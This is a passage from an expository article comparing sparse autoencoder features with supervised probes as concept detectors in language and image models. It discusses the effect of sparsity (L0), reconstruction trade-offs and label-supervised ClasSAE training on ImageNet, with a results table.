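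They trained several types of SAE with 4,096 features, matched each feature to the concept whose direction was most similar, and used the feature as a detector for that concept. The best type reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent concepts. Logistic regression had the advantage of learning from labels, which the SAE features did not have. But the comparison shows that SAEs can fall short even when every concept is a linear direction, so the poor results can be explained without assuming a mismatch between SAEs and the way language models represent concepts.

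The type of SAE that reconstructed the activations best was a poor detector of concepts, with low F1 scores. It chose its active features by matching pursuit, the greedy method that had also given poor results in Rigamonti and colleagues' image experiments. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same concepts into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, this SAE's reconstruction improved but its features became worse detectors. Its more flexible encoder seems to have exploited accidental overlaps between concepts. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues likewise warn that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

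### When L0 is too low

An SAE with too few active features has to merge concepts or leave some out. Suppose two concepts with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) often occur together, but only one feature may be active. A feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the input (1, 1) perfectly, while a feature for either concept alone would miss half its squared length. The merged feature also responds when only one of the concepts is present, so a classifier cannot determine from it which one is present.

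*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* measured such merging on artificial data with overlapping concepts. For each concept, the researchers found the features that were active for all its training examples, then identified the inputs that activated all of those features. At an L0 of about 2, more than one concept had the same set of inputs in 59% of cases with ReLU SAEs and 76% with top-k SAEs. At an L0 of about 64, roughly three quarters of the sets contained no other complete concept.

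A feature can also miss some instances of the concept it represents. In one top-k SAE for Gemma 2, with about 4,000 features and an L0 of 40, a feature that responded to an "s" near the start of a token was inactive for 682 tokens that begin with "s". A probe that relied on this feature would miss all 682. For 306 of them, a more specific feature for "st" was active instead. As L0 rose, the probability that the general feature was active alongside the specific one grew from 0.41 to 0.99.

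A high L0 has drawbacks too. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, raising L0 increased the features' recall but reduced their precision, because they also became active for inputs without the concept. An L0 of about 25 suited most types of SAE. In the geometric study, denser SAEs generally needed to combine more features to identify a concept. For instance, on photographs in ten classes, combining five ReLU features raised the F1 for tench, a kind of fish, from 0.45 to 0.77.

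The best number of features also depends on the type of SAE. Of 15 image and text classes, 13 had their best ReLU score with several features, but 12 had their best score overall with a single top-k feature. A top-k feature is active only if its pre-activation is among the k largest, so other features can affect where it is active, and its boundary need not be flat like that of a single ReLU feature.

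Lowering L0 can make each feature's remaining activations more specific while leaving more examples of a class without an active feature that a probe can use. This may reconcile the Jensen-Shannon results with the probe results.

### Sparsity or labels

An SAE, like sparse coding, learns only to reconstruct its input, so some researchers add a second objective. In *Beyond Matryoshka*, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise whole texts or images, and added a contrastive loss to make the codes better for telling items apart. They report better accuracy and faster retrieval than with dense embeddings shortened to save space. A sparse code with 32 active features can choose them from thousands, while a dense embedding cut to 32 numbers always uses the same 32. The result supports using sparse codes when storage or computation is limited,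 but it doesn't show how they compare with full-length dense embeddings.

*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) uses class labels directly. As the SAE learns to reconstruct image embeddings, it also learns a table that assigns each feature to one or more classes. The total number of assignments is limited, so a feature cannot belong to every class. An image's score for a class is the share of its active features that the table assigns to that class. If three of four active features belong to "cat" and one to "dog", the scores are 0.75 and 0.25. Training adjusts both the table and the features to raise the correct class's score relative to the others.

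They tested this on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, using 16,384 features. For SAEs trained without labels, they built the table after training, based on how much more often each feature was active for images of a given class than for images in general. No SAE had a separately trained classifier.

| SAE | Labels in SAE training | L0 | Variance reconstructed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
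| L1 penalty | None | 346 | 89.9% | 76.0% |
| Top-k over a batch | None | 381 | 97.3% | 0.2% |
| ClasSAE, soft gradient | Correct | 380 | 93.4% | 75.0% |
| ClasSAE, top-k over a batch | Correct | 378 | 91.0% | 78.9% |
| ClasSAE, L1 penalty | Correct | 444 | 86.4% | 79.9% |
| ClasSAE, soft gradient | Shuffled | 381 | 97.7% | 0.1% |

All six codes had between 2% and 3% of their features active, but accuracy ranged from chance to almost 80%, so the level of sparsity cannot explain the differences. The results with shuffled labels also rule out the possibility that the extra training objective helps regardless of what the labels are.

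The unlabelled top-k code may still have contained class information despite its 0.2% accuracy, because the scoring rule counts active features without using the strength of their responses. A trained probe might well have recovered much more. Comparing the two SAEs with an L1 penalty gives a better idea of what labels add. Accuracy was 3.9 percentage points higher with labels, although the labelled SAE also had a higher L0. The unlabelled one still beat the soft-gradient version of ClasSAE, so labels were not essential for good accuracy. The table has no linear probe on the original embeddings, so it does not show whether any of these codes improved on the dense representation.

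Training with labels also spread each class over more features. Stępień and colleagues removed the features most closely tied to one class and measured how much more this harmed a probe for that class than probes for others. With 20 features removed, the difference was 0.45 for the unlabelled top-k SAE and at most 0.08 for the three versions of ClasSAE with correct labels. With 600 removed, it was 0.05 for the unlabelled SAE and 0.47 to 0.52 for those versions of ClasSAE. A probe limited to a handful of features might therefore benefit least from training with labels.
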